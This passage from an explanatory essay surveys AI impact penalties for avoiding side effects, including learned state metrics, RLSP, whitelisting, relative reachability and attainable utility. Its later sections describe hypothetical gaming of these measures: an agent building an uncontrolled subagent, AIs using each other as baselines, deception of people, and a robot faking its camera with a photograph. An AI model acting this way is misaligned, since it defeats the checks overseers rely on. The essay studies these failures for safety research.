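| The person can't influence it | Weather | Distant plane |

Only the curtain matters for choosing the best action, so Wang and colleagues treat the other three as noise, even though frightening the bird is a side effect.

Their model has three parts. The first contains what the agent can control and needs for its task. The second changes independently of the agent. The third can respond to anything, but affects neither the reward nor the other two parts. Training makes the three parts together reproduce the images while keeping as little information as possible in the first. The agent plans using only the first part. A simpler version has no third part, so the bird stays in the first.

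On the project's website, Wang and colleagues show a case where the first part contained only the positions of the robot and its target. That is ideal for the task, but a penalty on this part would miss everything else the robot might disturb. The method has had mixed results even for control. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that it had moderate performance and high variability with distractions.

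Several related methods separate the parts of the state that the agent can control from those it can't. Iso-Dream, by Pan, Zhu and colleagues, does this with inverse dynamics. *CF-JEPA* (2026) needs no reward. It feeds the action only into the controllable part of its model, lets the other part change on its own, and uses only the controllable part for control. According to the paper, this should work well for background noise but not for anything that directly interferes with the task, such as an object blocking the camera's view.

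*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the embedding of an existing world model into four groups that match the four cells of the curtain table. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the model predicts reward from the two groups that should affect reward. It scored 14% higher than the original world model on tasks without distractions. When the background changed, the groups used to predict reward did not encode the change.

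To limit side effects, a designer could penalise distance in the group for things that are controllable but don't affect the reward. Ideally, this group would contain the bird and the vase but neither the plane nor the task itself. However, Jha and colleagues start from a frozen encoder that was trained to reconstruct images and may already have discarded the vase.

### Controllable does not mean important

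For the household robot, ideal versions of these methods would have to record the following changes:

| Change | Bisimulation, box reward only | One-step inverse model | Multi-step inverse model | Controllable part of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight fades | No | No | No | No |
| Draught moves the curtain | No | No | No | No |
| Robot opens the curtain | No | No, its own movement is enough | Yes | Yes |
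| Robot stirs up dust | No | No, its own movement is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Robot breaks the vase | No | No, its own movement is enough | Yes, but without a guarantee | Yes |
| Nudged vase falls 500 steps later | No | No | Only with a long enough horizon | Yes, once it falls |

The methods that record the vase also record the dust and the opened curtain, because the robot caused all three. In the earlier dusty-carpet example, even a perfect measure of controllability would not change either route's score, so the robot would still never take the detour.

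An accurate inaction baseline already removes changes the robot can't influence. Separating out the controllable part is therefore more useful when the designer has only a starting-state baseline, or a simulator whose random events differ from the real ones. In those cases, it could stop the daylight and the draught from adding to the distance.

Ignoring what the agent can't influence is also much safer than ignoring what its task doesn't need, because an agent can't cause side effects in things it can't influence. But a learned model may misjudge what the agent can influence. If the robot never touched the gas valve during training, the model may treat the amount of gas in the room as part of the background. A penalty that ignores the background would then miss the leak when the robot first knocks the valve open.

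The experiments don't show how often such mistakes would happen, because none of them measures side effects. They measure task reward, noise removal, or how accurately an encoder identifies states such as the position of a robot arm. The distractions in Luo and colleagues' study were random noise and backgrounds that the agent could not affect, so an encoder could get a perfect denoising score without being tested on an object that the agent can break but that doesn't affect the reward. Whether these metrics would improve a whole-state distance penalty is untested.

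## Can people teach a metric which changes matter?

A metric trained on how the world responds to actions can record that the robot caused both the dust and the broken vase, but not that people mind only the vase. That information has to come from people. A designer can ask them to compare situations, study how they have arranged their surroundings, watch which changes they allow, or have them rate changes directly.

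### Asking which situations are alike

Two people who rate the difference between two rooms from 1 to 10 may use the scale differently. It is easier to show them three rooms and ask which is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that this question doesn't require people to share a scale, or even to know how similar two things seem to them.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained an embedding of robot movements this way. Their method has three steps:

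1. Show a person three movements and ask which two are most similar.
2. Pass all three through a network and measure the squared Euclidean distances between their embeddings.
3. Adjust the network until the similar pair are closer to each other than either is to the third, by at least a margin α.

If A and P are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the error that training reduces is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

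plus the same expression with A and P swapped.

Suppose the designer of the household robot shows somebody the untouched room, the room with the curtain open and the room with the vase broken, and the person picks the first two as most alike. But the network puts the open curtain 4 units from the untouched room, the broken vase 1 unit from it, and the two changed rooms 5 units apart. With α = 1, the error is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 measured from the untouched room and 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 from the room with the open curtain. Training reduces the error by moving the open curtain closer to the untouched room and the broken vase further away.

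Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people. In the harder of two environments, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person, and each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people's preferences depended on only four quantities, such as the cup's angle and its distance from the laptop. With 1,000 answers, the embedding predicted these four quantities better than embeddings trained to reconstruct the movements or to predict people's preferences between them. With 100 answers, it had no advantage in learning new preferences.

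Ten real people then answered 100 questions each about a version with two relevant quantities, the arm's distance from the table and from the laptop. The resulting embedding was about twice as good at predicting these quantities as a network with random weights. It also helped predict people's preferences, including those of people whose answers weren't used to train it, but the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to choose when both quantities changed. Bobu and colleagues had told the participants in advance which two quantities mattered, so the study doesn't show that such questions can reveal concerns the designer hasn't thought of.

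Answers of this kind give the order of changes more reliably than their size, and a penalty needs both. Suppose the robot has to open the curtain to take the detour, moving the box adds 1 unit, and the changes add up. Two embeddings could both fit the person's answer if the margin is small:

| Distance for open curtain | Distance for broken vase | Detour | Short route | λ for which the detour is best |
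|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 − 1.1λ | 9.5 − 4λ | About 0.17 to 8.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 9 − 4λ | 9.5 − 4.1λ | None |

More questions, with changes of intermediate size, would narrow down the distances.

### Millions of answers about photographs

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, applied odd-one-out answers to large image networks. They started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Even this covers few of the possible comparisons, so they used the answers to train a "teacher" network that could produce more:

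1. They took an existing image network and fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings, so that the similarities between them matched the estimated probability of each human answer. A further term discouraged the transformation from changing which images were close neighbours.
2. They sorted about 1.3 million other photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher answered the odd-one-out question for every set.
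3. They trained other image networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a term that kept each network close to its original weights.

They tested the results on new human answers. Guessing would score about 33%, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others:

| Kind of comparison | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
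| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The networks can score higher than people on the first row because predicting the majority is easier than agreeing with it as an individual. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures before training, and near other animals afterwards.

This is a clear improvement on embeddings that mostly follow appearance, but it may still not treat breaking a vase as a large change. Each of the 1,854 objects appears in a single photograph, so nobody compared a vase with the same vase in pieces. The training also tended to move images of the same everyday category closer together, which may shrink the distance between a whole vase and a chipped one. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their models ignore the context of a judgement and that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures. Context matters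 a great deal for side effects, because water spilled on a tiled floor looks much like water spilled on the only copy of a manuscript but does far less harm.

### Reading preferences from the room

A penalty on change assumes that people have arranged the world roughly as they want it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses that arrangement to infer which features people care about. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk round it.

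Their algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It describes the wishes of a person, Alice, as a weighted sum of features, which are quantities the designer has defined, such as the number of broken vases. It then finds the weights θ that make the observed room s₀ most probable:

1. Start with a guess for θ.
2. Simulate what Alice might have done before the robot arrived if those were her wishes. The simulation assumes that she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random between actions of similar value.
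3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀. The total is p(s₀ | θ).
4. Adjust θ to increase this total, and repeat.

The robot then maximises a weighted sum of its task reward and Alice's inferred reward.

The evidence that Alice cares about the vase comes from trips on which she could have broken it but didn't. Suppose she would break it on half her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on one trip in 100 if she did. The vase is then about twice as likely (0.99/0.5) to survive one trip if she cares, and about 930 times as likely to survive ten. But if it stands in a corner that Alice never has a reason to visit, it would be intact in either case, so the robot can't learn anything about her wishes from its condition.

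Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with several alternatives in small grid worlds. One was a penalty on the distance between the current features and the starting features, which is a whole-state distance penalty with a starting-state baseline:

| Test | Distance penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's direct route | Goes round it | Goes round it |
| A toy train moves along a track | Breaks the train to keep it in one place | Leaves the train alone |
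| Alice has been picking apples, and the robot has no task reward | Does nothing | Picks apples |
| A train needs a new battery, but the task reward doesn't mention it | Lets the train stop | Fits the battery |
| A vase stands where Alice never had a reason to go | Goes round it | Breaks it |

RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, an irrelevant variable that made the distance penalty destructive. The position kept changing and didn't help to explain the state of the room. RLSP can also encourage good changes, which a distance penalty cannot do. But it failed the last test, which the distance penalty passed without any information about Alice. When the robot doesn't know where Alice started, it also considers histories in which she would have passed the vase, so it can learn from finding the vase intact.

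The inferred wishes can be wrong even when the robot behaves well. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running. RLSP concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because a dislike of batteries would explain its absence equally well. A robot with that belief might throw away spare batteries in another house.

Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm the features and exact rules of each grid world, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. Without the rules, a robot can hardly tell whether people put an object where it is or it got there by itself. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) introduced Deep RLSP, a version that trains a network to simulate backwards in time from the observed state. With this method, simulated robots performed tasks fairly well after learning from a few observed states,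 and in some cases imitated a skill from a single state. Those results concern what a robot should do, and don't show whether it would leave a vase alone. The paper also concludes that the state of the environment can't completely replace direct information about rewards.

### Learning which changes are allowed

In his 2018 blog post *Worrying about the Vase*, Alexander Turner proposed whitelisting. The agent recognises objects, observes which changes from one kind of object to another are acceptable, and adds them to a list. It is then penalised for causing any change that isn't on the list. After watching somebody cook, it might add "egg becomes omelette". If "vase becomes broken vase" never occurs in the examples, the agent is still penalised for breaking a vase.

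A gap in these examples only makes the agent overcautious, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden effects allows harm. The vase in the corner would also be safe, because the agent needs no evidence that anybody cares about it.

The list's usefulness depends on its categories. After an afternoon of watching an office worker shred old receipts, the agent could learn that "paper becomes shredded paper" is acceptable, even when the paper is a will. Narrower categories would separate the two but would need many more examples. Changes within a category also go unpenalised, so emptying a medicine bottle adds nothing to the penalty if the agent sees a bottle before and after. And if somebody drops a vase while the agent is watching, the accident may end up on the list of acceptable changes.

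An agent can also ask a human overseer which features it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent chooses the most informative questions to ask. They also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to request feedback instead of just subtracting it from the reward. The household robot could then ask once whether it may open the curtain, and nobody would have to anticipate the question.

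### Ratings and shared penalties

Naiff and Goel propose training a measure of impact on human ratings, much as developers train chatbots on human feedback. The agent would first learn a world model. People would then rate the impact of the agent's actions, and developers would train a separate classifier to predict those ratings from the world model's predicted outcomes. Because the classifier is separate, training it doesn't alter the world model. Naiff and Goel hope this separation will also prevent later changes to the world model from breaking the learned idea of impact, which is a risk with penalties defined in advance.

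They report no experiment, and they warn that an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. They also regard ChatGPT's refusals as a rough precedent, since its developers made it decline some risky requests even though some users would have benefited from an answer. But people found many ways around those refusals.

Such a classifier would be more useful if it worked for many tasks. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning one impact regulariser across many tasks. To do this, a designer would train the part of the agent that predicts side effects separately from the part that handles the task, and replace only the task part when the task changes.

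Bobu and colleagues' simulations partly test this suggestion, because one of their comparison methods learned a shared embedding from the preferences of several simulated people. The embedding was better when learned from 10 people's preferences than from one person's. But when the same total number of answers was spread over 50 people, it was worse than a random network's embedding in the simpler environment. More variety across tasks therefore doesn't make up for too little data on each. The simulations used these embeddings to predict preferences, not to penalise side effects, so the suggestion remains largely untested.

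Language models and vision-language models, which take both text and images, could in principle rate changes without asking people each time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a side-effect penalty on such a model's judgements of how much a change matters. The closest evidence comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues, who gave their odd-one-out test to two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better ordinary image networks, but did substantially worse than the networks trained on human similarity judgements. Newer models may do better, and picking the odd one out among photographs differs from judging damage. A language model could also use context that an image lacks, such as the fact that a sheet of paper is a will.

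### Is this value learning again?

All these methods use information about what people want, which low-impact AI was meant to do without. A designer who has to learn people's values to measure side effects might as well give those values to the agent as its reward. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepted most of this. She thought preferences could enter a measure through its representation, the weights on different outcomes, or both, and she wasn't certain that learning them this way would be easier than learning values in general.

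She asks only that an impact measure be easier to learn, and elsewhere she suggested that RLSP plausibly qualifies, because it learns something like an impact measure from the starting state without asking people any questions. This is a fair point about the vase in the middle of the room. But RLSP instead needs a designer's list of features and a model of how the world works, so in a real house much of the difficulty would move to providing those.

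Naiff and Goel give two reasons why impact might be easier. The first is that people may agree more about the size of a change than about its value. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event but disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about the size of a change, a designer could use the highest rating anyone gives.

They offer no data on agreement, and an invasion is an easy case to agree on. For comparison, one person's odd-one-out answers about broadly different objects matched the majority only 62% of the time. The highest-rating rule also becomes stricter as more people take part. If each person wrongly rates 1% of harmless changes as serious, and their mistakes are independent, 300 people will together mark 95% of them as serious. Averaging the ratings would solve this, but it could hide a change that matters greatly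 to one person, such as the loss of a family photograph.

Their second reason is that errors towards caution are tolerable. If an agent should stay below some level of impact, its impact measure needs to be accurate only below that level. Above it, the measure just has to be good enough to steer the agent back. Overestimating impact makes the agent somewhat less useful, whereas an error in a full model of human values can make it pursue the wrong goal.

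This works for a fixed limit on impact but can fail for a weighted penalty. Suppose moving the box adds 1 unit and breaking the vase adds 2, and the learned measure wrongly adds 3 for harmless dust on the detour. The detour then counts as 4 units and the short route as 3. As with the dusty carpet earlier, the short route scores higher at every λ, so an error towards caution makes the robot break the vase whenever λ is low enough for it to move. A fixed limit of 2 units would forbid both routes, and the robot would stand still. But if the designer then raised the limit to 3.5 to get the robot moving, the new limit would permit the short route and not the detour.

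### Changes that nobody has judged

An unfamiliar change is the harder test for both replies. Suppose the robot can knock open a gas valve that nobody has touched, mentioned or included in a question.

Nothing in the similarity answers requires an embedding trained on them to record the valve. It might do so anyway because of its earlier training, or it might have learned to leave out everything the answers didn't depend on. RLSP would give the valve almost no weight, as it did with the vase in the corner. A classifier trained on ratings would have to extrapolate from familiar changes that resemble the open valve. Whitelisting would penalise the robot for opening the valve, as long as the agent can tell an open valve from a closed one. A plain distance penalty would too, if the valve is part of the state.

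Agreement between people can't help here, because there are no judgements to agree on. A measure that errs towards caution can help, but methods that look for evidence that people care about a change tend to err the other way when they find none. It is safer to count every change by default and use human information only to discount changes that people have shown they don't mind.

That brings back the irrelevant variation that the learning was supposed to remove, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose the robot causes 50 harmless changes of 1 unit each on either route, besides moving the box and perhaps breaking the vase. With no discounts, no value of λ makes it take the detour. If people approve 40 of the harmless changes, the other 10 still count, so the detour scores 9 − 11λ and the short route 9.5 − 13λ, and the detour is best for any λ between 0.25 and about 0.82. Approving just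 16 would still leave a very narrow range. People therefore don't have to judge everything, as long as the harmless changes they haven't judged add about the same to each route.

Asking about new changes as they arise would widen that range, but it relies on people understanding what they approve. In the chemical plant, an overseer shown two colourless gases might well approve the toxic one. The default penalty protects people from the unfamiliar gas only until somebody who doesn't recognise the danger tells the controller to ignore that gas.

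## Is the state of the world the right thing to measure?

Most of the penalties so far start from a change in the state, and most of the repairs try to make the size of that change match how much people mind it. Alexander Turner, who proposed whitelisting in 2018, later argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that change in the state is the wrong starting point. He wrote it under his pen name, TurnTrout (2019).

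### Why an event feels important

Turner argued that an event feels like a big deal to people when it changes how well they can get what they want. Losing your keys moves only a few grams of metal, but you can't get into your house. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously without affecting anyone's plans.

One possible reply is that people do judge changes in the state, but they use a better description of it than particle positions. Turner considers two versions of this reply. In one, the judgement depends on how a person currently describes the world. He asks readers to imagine that they forget what everything is made of but can still go about their day, and that they then receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as big as ever, even though their description of the world would have lost most of its detail.

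In the other version, the judgement uses a fixed description, so a change in someone's beliefs about physics shouldn't affect the judgement. But people who learn that everything consists of particles sometimes conclude that love can't exist. Turner remembers that during such a crisis, he was unsure what was a big deal. He explains that he had lost track of what was worth wanting, so he could no longer tell which events helped or hindered it.

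He accepts that an event can matter only if something physical is different, but denies that we can judge how much it matters from the size of the physical difference. This fits the household robot's room well, since the dust and the new curtain folds don't affect people's plans.

The evidence is thin, consisting of thought experiments and one person's memory. It also concerns how people judge events, which a designer doesn't have to copy. Daniel Filan commented that he would start with cases where an AI does unwanted damage and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that he had chosen his order mainly to make the ideas easier to explain, and told another commenter that his theory explained people's judgements but wasn't yet a guide to what to build. The stars example is also a weaker objection to a penalty than to a definition. If the agent can't reach the stars either, they are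 in the same place as in the inaction baseline and add no distance.

One compromise, discussed under Arbital's page on low impact, is to treat the size of a change only as a clue to its importance. A commenter pointed out that if 1% of big changes are important, an agent that can recognise big changes can at least flag each one as having a 1% chance of being important. The reply was that people can check only so many flags. If ten people each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks, they get through 440 items a day, so they would miss a catastrophe that the agent ranked 1,000th.

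### What the agent can still do

Two well-known measures replace distance with ability. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts the states that the agent can no longer get to. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᴺ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives. With γ = 1, this is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The penalty compares the actual state s with the baseline s′:

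relative reachability = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Turner's alternative, from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, starts from the idea that a bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals. His attainable utility measure compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

attainable utility = average over goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

V_g(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent could collect from s if g were its goal. Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while attainable utility also penalises gains, which is meant to stop an agent from acquiring power.

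If the box can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken, there are four states. With γ = 1, a robot that takes the detour can still reach all four, because it can carry the box back. A robot that breaks the vase can reach only two, so its penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The detour scores 9 and the short route 9.5 − 0.5λ, so the detour is best for any λ above 1. There is no upper limit on λ because changes the robot can undo, such as moving the box or opening the curtain, incur no penalty.

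For attainable utility, suppose the robot has three alternative goals, each worth 1 point if ever achieved: a whole vase, the box on the left and the box on the right. Breaking the vase rules out one of the three, so the penalty is 1/3, and the detour is best for any λ above 1.5. Neither calculation required the designer to specify how far a whole vase is from a broken one.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on how much damage the agent does. A simpler measure, which penalises the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for a hundred, but each additional broken vase adds much less than the one before. In a room with many vases, breaking one makes half the states unreachable, breaking two makes three quarters unreachable, and breaking ten makes 99.9% unreachable.

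Dust has the same effect if the robot can't put it back. Suppose ten specks each have two possible positions and the robot moves them all permanently. The penalty is already 0.999, and breaking the vase then adds less than 0.0005. The problem is worse in a chaotic world. Krakovna notes that every action there, including inaction, is irreversible and leads to a different set of exact states. Relative reachability over exact states would then give every action except the null action the maximum penalty. She thinks attainable utility could still work, because a goal that rewards the presence of vases becomes harder to achieve after the vase breaks, however the air moves.

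The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Turner and colleagues point out that estimating reachability directly requires considering every pair of states. Their SafeLife environments have billions of states, and even one billion states form 10¹⁸ pairs.

### Which goals?

Attainable utility needs a list of goals, and choosing them could be as hard as choosing variables. Krakovna objects that randomly chosen goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

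Turner replied that she was assuming goals defined over states. In the version he proposed for the real world, a goal assigns reward to sequences of the agent's actions and observations. A robot with a camera never observes individual molecules, so none of its goals can be about them. He also expects the exact goals to matter little for a powerful agent. Almost any goal is easier for an agent to achieve with more energy, money and control, and almost impossible once the agent is switched off. An action that greatly increases the agent's power should therefore change its prospects for most goals, even odd ones.

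Experiments give this some support. In small grid worlds, preserving the agent's ability to pursue many random goals often preserved its ability to pursue the correct one, even when the correct goal wasn't among them. In SafeLife, a single invented goal reduced side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals rise and fall together, so one goal can stand in for many. But their results with four and eight goals surprised them, because adding goals had reduced side effects in the small worlds.

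This reply works better for changes in power than for broken vases, because breaking a vase has almost no effect on the robot's power. If each goal were to brighten or darken one randomly chosen pixel of the camera's image, only about 0.5% of the goals would concern the vase's 36 pixels. A designer could compensate with a large λ if everything else the robot did were reversible, but errors in estimating the other 99.5% of goals could easily hide the effect of breaking the vase.

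Turner's argument concerns what people can achieve, but his formula measures what the agent can achieve. A commenter on TurnTrout's post objected that measuring people's abilities directly would require a detailed understanding of their values and concepts, which a state measure does not seem to need. Matthew Barnett answered that slightly wrong goals should do less harm in a penalty than in the agent's main objective.

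John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty. People's goals concern things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI could preserve their belief that they can make ghosts happy, which encourages deception, or it could try to preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, which is meaningless. Turner agreed, and noted that an AI that protects a driver's own estimate of their prospects has a reason to distract them when they are about to notice that the road ends at a cliff. He conceded that the mathematics wasn't ready to serve as an explicit objective. His method instead penalises the agent for changing its own power, and relies on this to keep it from obstructing people.

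### Acting through another agent

A measure of one agent's abilities can miss what happens when that agent builds another agent, called a subagent. Suppose attainable utility penalises a robot for becoming able to open a safe. The robot builds a helper that it doesn't control, and the helper works out the combination. The robot avoids the penalty because its own abilities haven't changed.

Stuart Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains why a distance over the state doesn't have this weakness under the inaction baseline. If the helper empties the safe, the contents are out of place, and the distance is the same as if the robot had emptied it. But the distance doesn't reflect the danger while the helper merely knows the combination.

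| Penalty | Can a subagent evade it under the inaction baseline? | Under the stepwise inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over many variables | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Mostly | Yes |

Relative reachability still works if the robot builds a helper, because it penalises the robot for losing the ability to reach a state, and a helper doesn't restore that ability. Naiff and Goel warn that a powerful enough agent can still undermine the measure by doing a great deal of damage while keeping most states within reach. Such an agent could also persuade a person to act on its behalf, without building anything.

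The stepwise baseline fails for every measure because it compares the agent's last action with the null action. Once the helper exists, the robot takes the null action at every step. The actual and baseline states are then identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

Krakovna replied that the designer can simulate the future from both states, as with delayed harm. At the step when the robot builds the helper, only one of these futures contains the helper's actions. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building the helper must also be larger than the penalty for doing the task another way. A capable helper can control its effects on the measured goals very precisely, so building it might be the option with the smallest penalty.

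Even the inaction baseline loses its advantage if another agent would step in. Arbital describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do almost the same things, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, however much they change the world together. If the baseline restarts with each task, an agent could build such a backup during one task and benefit from it in the next.

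### Choosing variables by what travels

A designer who wants to keep measuring the state can accept much of Turner's criticism and look for better variables. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth proposed a way to find them. He said that people care about windows and trees, not molecules rattling in the air, so a designer should measure impact in high-level terms. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe its lid.

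His natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

- Many different kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.
- People mostly use these concepts.
- The concepts mostly come from information that stays relevant far away.

The mathematics concerns the third claim. Wentworth draws nested boundaries around a system, so that the system can affect distant things only through each boundary in turn. His "telephone theorem" states that, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, information stays relevant at a great distance only if each boundary passes it on almost perfectly, and noise destroys the rest.

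Suppose 500 people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each gets it wrong 1% of the time. The correlation between the first and last messages is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Even a small error rate erases almost all of the message, so only a small summary survives over long distances.

For the robot's room, this suggests replacing the positions of about 10²⁷ atoms of air with a temperature, a pressure and perhaps a few numbers for draughts. Each solid object would have its six numbers. Nobody would have to list what to protect, because the variables would follow from how information spreads.

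The distance would still include some things that nobody minds, such as an open curtain that a person across the street can see. The Earth's orbit is information that lasts, so the AI that would sacrifice humanity to correct it would still have the same incentive. The summary can also omit something valuable. If the robot burns the only copy of a manuscript that nobody has read, almost no trace of the text travels beyond the room.

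The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much each variable should count. Describing a whole vase takes six numbers, but describing 200 fragments takes 1,200, so the designer needs a rule for comparing lists of different lengths. A rule that treats the extra numbers as changes would weight breakages heavily, including breaking eggs for an omelette.

In 2022, Wentworth had theorems about how information spreads in worlds with local interactions. They did not yet cover which kinds of agents would arrive at the same concepts, and he called the claim about human concepts an obvious next guess. The theorems support the idea that small summaries exist, but they don't show that a trained network would find them or that they would match what people object to.

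Wentworth also thinks his idea is close to Turner's. In a large world, most goals concern things that are far away, and an agent can affect them only through information that reaches them. Averaging over many goals should therefore pick out the same summaries. This partly answers Krakovna's objection to random goals. If the robot can't control where one distant molecule ends up, nothing it does changes the chance of achieving a goal about that molecule, so the goal adds nothing to the penalty.

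### When the world model changes

An AI that keeps learning may start to describe the world in new terms. In Arbital's example, an AI replaces atoms with quarks in its model of the world. Its measured impact then falls to zero even though the vase still breaks, because nothing in the new model counts as an atom under the measure.

Arbital's page on *ontology identification* analyses the same problem for an AI that tries to make diamonds. Its designer defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The AI represents a carbon atom as a token labelled 6, so it counts tokens labelled 6 that are linked to four more. If the AI later represents atoms as nuclei and electrons, those tokens disappear. A sensible AI would work out that "carbon" now means a nucleus with six protons, but the page reports no known candidate formula for this translation.

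Preventing the AI from changing the terms it uses to describe the world leads to a stranger failure. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits modern experiments contains a giant computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The AI would then care about diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. An impact penalty with the same restriction would measure changes to the atoms of this imaginary computer.

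The problem could arise long before any discovery in physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to store what it knows. With a learned embedding, retraining alone can cause it. In the first vase example, the detour was best for any λ between 0.25 and 9. Suppose the designer chooses λ = 3 and later retrains the world model. If the new distances are four times as large, the penalty acts like λ = 12 and the robot stands still. If they are a twentieth as large, it acts like λ = 0.15 and the robot breaks the vase.

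People also have to adapt their concepts to new situations. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Turner's post, gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, however high. Once there were aeroplanes, any flight over private land could be a trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suspects that people settled the question by asking what they wanted ownership for. Turner's account can use such an answer, but a plain distance includes no purpose to guide how a concept should be adapted.

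If Wentworth's hypothesis holds, the damage would be smaller. The new model would still contain something like a vase, because a vase is a useful summary whether it consists of atoms or quarks, but the designer would have to find it in the new model. Goals defined over observations avoid this step, since a camera sends the same image whatever the AI believes about physics, though they may stop working if the camera is replaced.

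### Changing the model on purpose

Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent's world model determines its penalty, the agent can also gain by changing the model to show a low impact. They consider this incentive stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, and report that research on low impact had paid little attention to tampering or to ordinary changes in the model.

Suppose the robot breaks the vase and then holds a photograph of the intact vase in front of its camera. If its model represents the photograph as the real vase, the short route scores 9.5 − λ and the detour 9 − λ, so the robot prefers the short route at every λ. Whether it would plan this depends on which model calculates the penalty. If the robot evaluates plans with its present model, it predicts a broken vase behind a photograph and counts the full distance, but if it learns from the penalties it receives,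 it may discover that photographs reduce them.

Observation-based goals cope best with new physics, but they are especially vulnerable here. If the robot can show its camera any image, it can still achieve the goal of seeing a whole vase after breaking the real one. Breaking the vase therefore hardly changes the robot's attainable utility, even if it never fakes the image. Variables defined as the signal on a particular wire, like Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-exchange figures, have a similar weakness, because whoever controls the wire controls the variable.

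A separate impact classifier with its own fixed model, similar to what Naiff and Goel suggest, would stop the agent from lowering the penalty by editing its beliefs. But the agent could still use the photograph to lower the penalty if both models used the same camera. As described earlier, a fixed model would also miss any harm that only the agent's newer model can predict.
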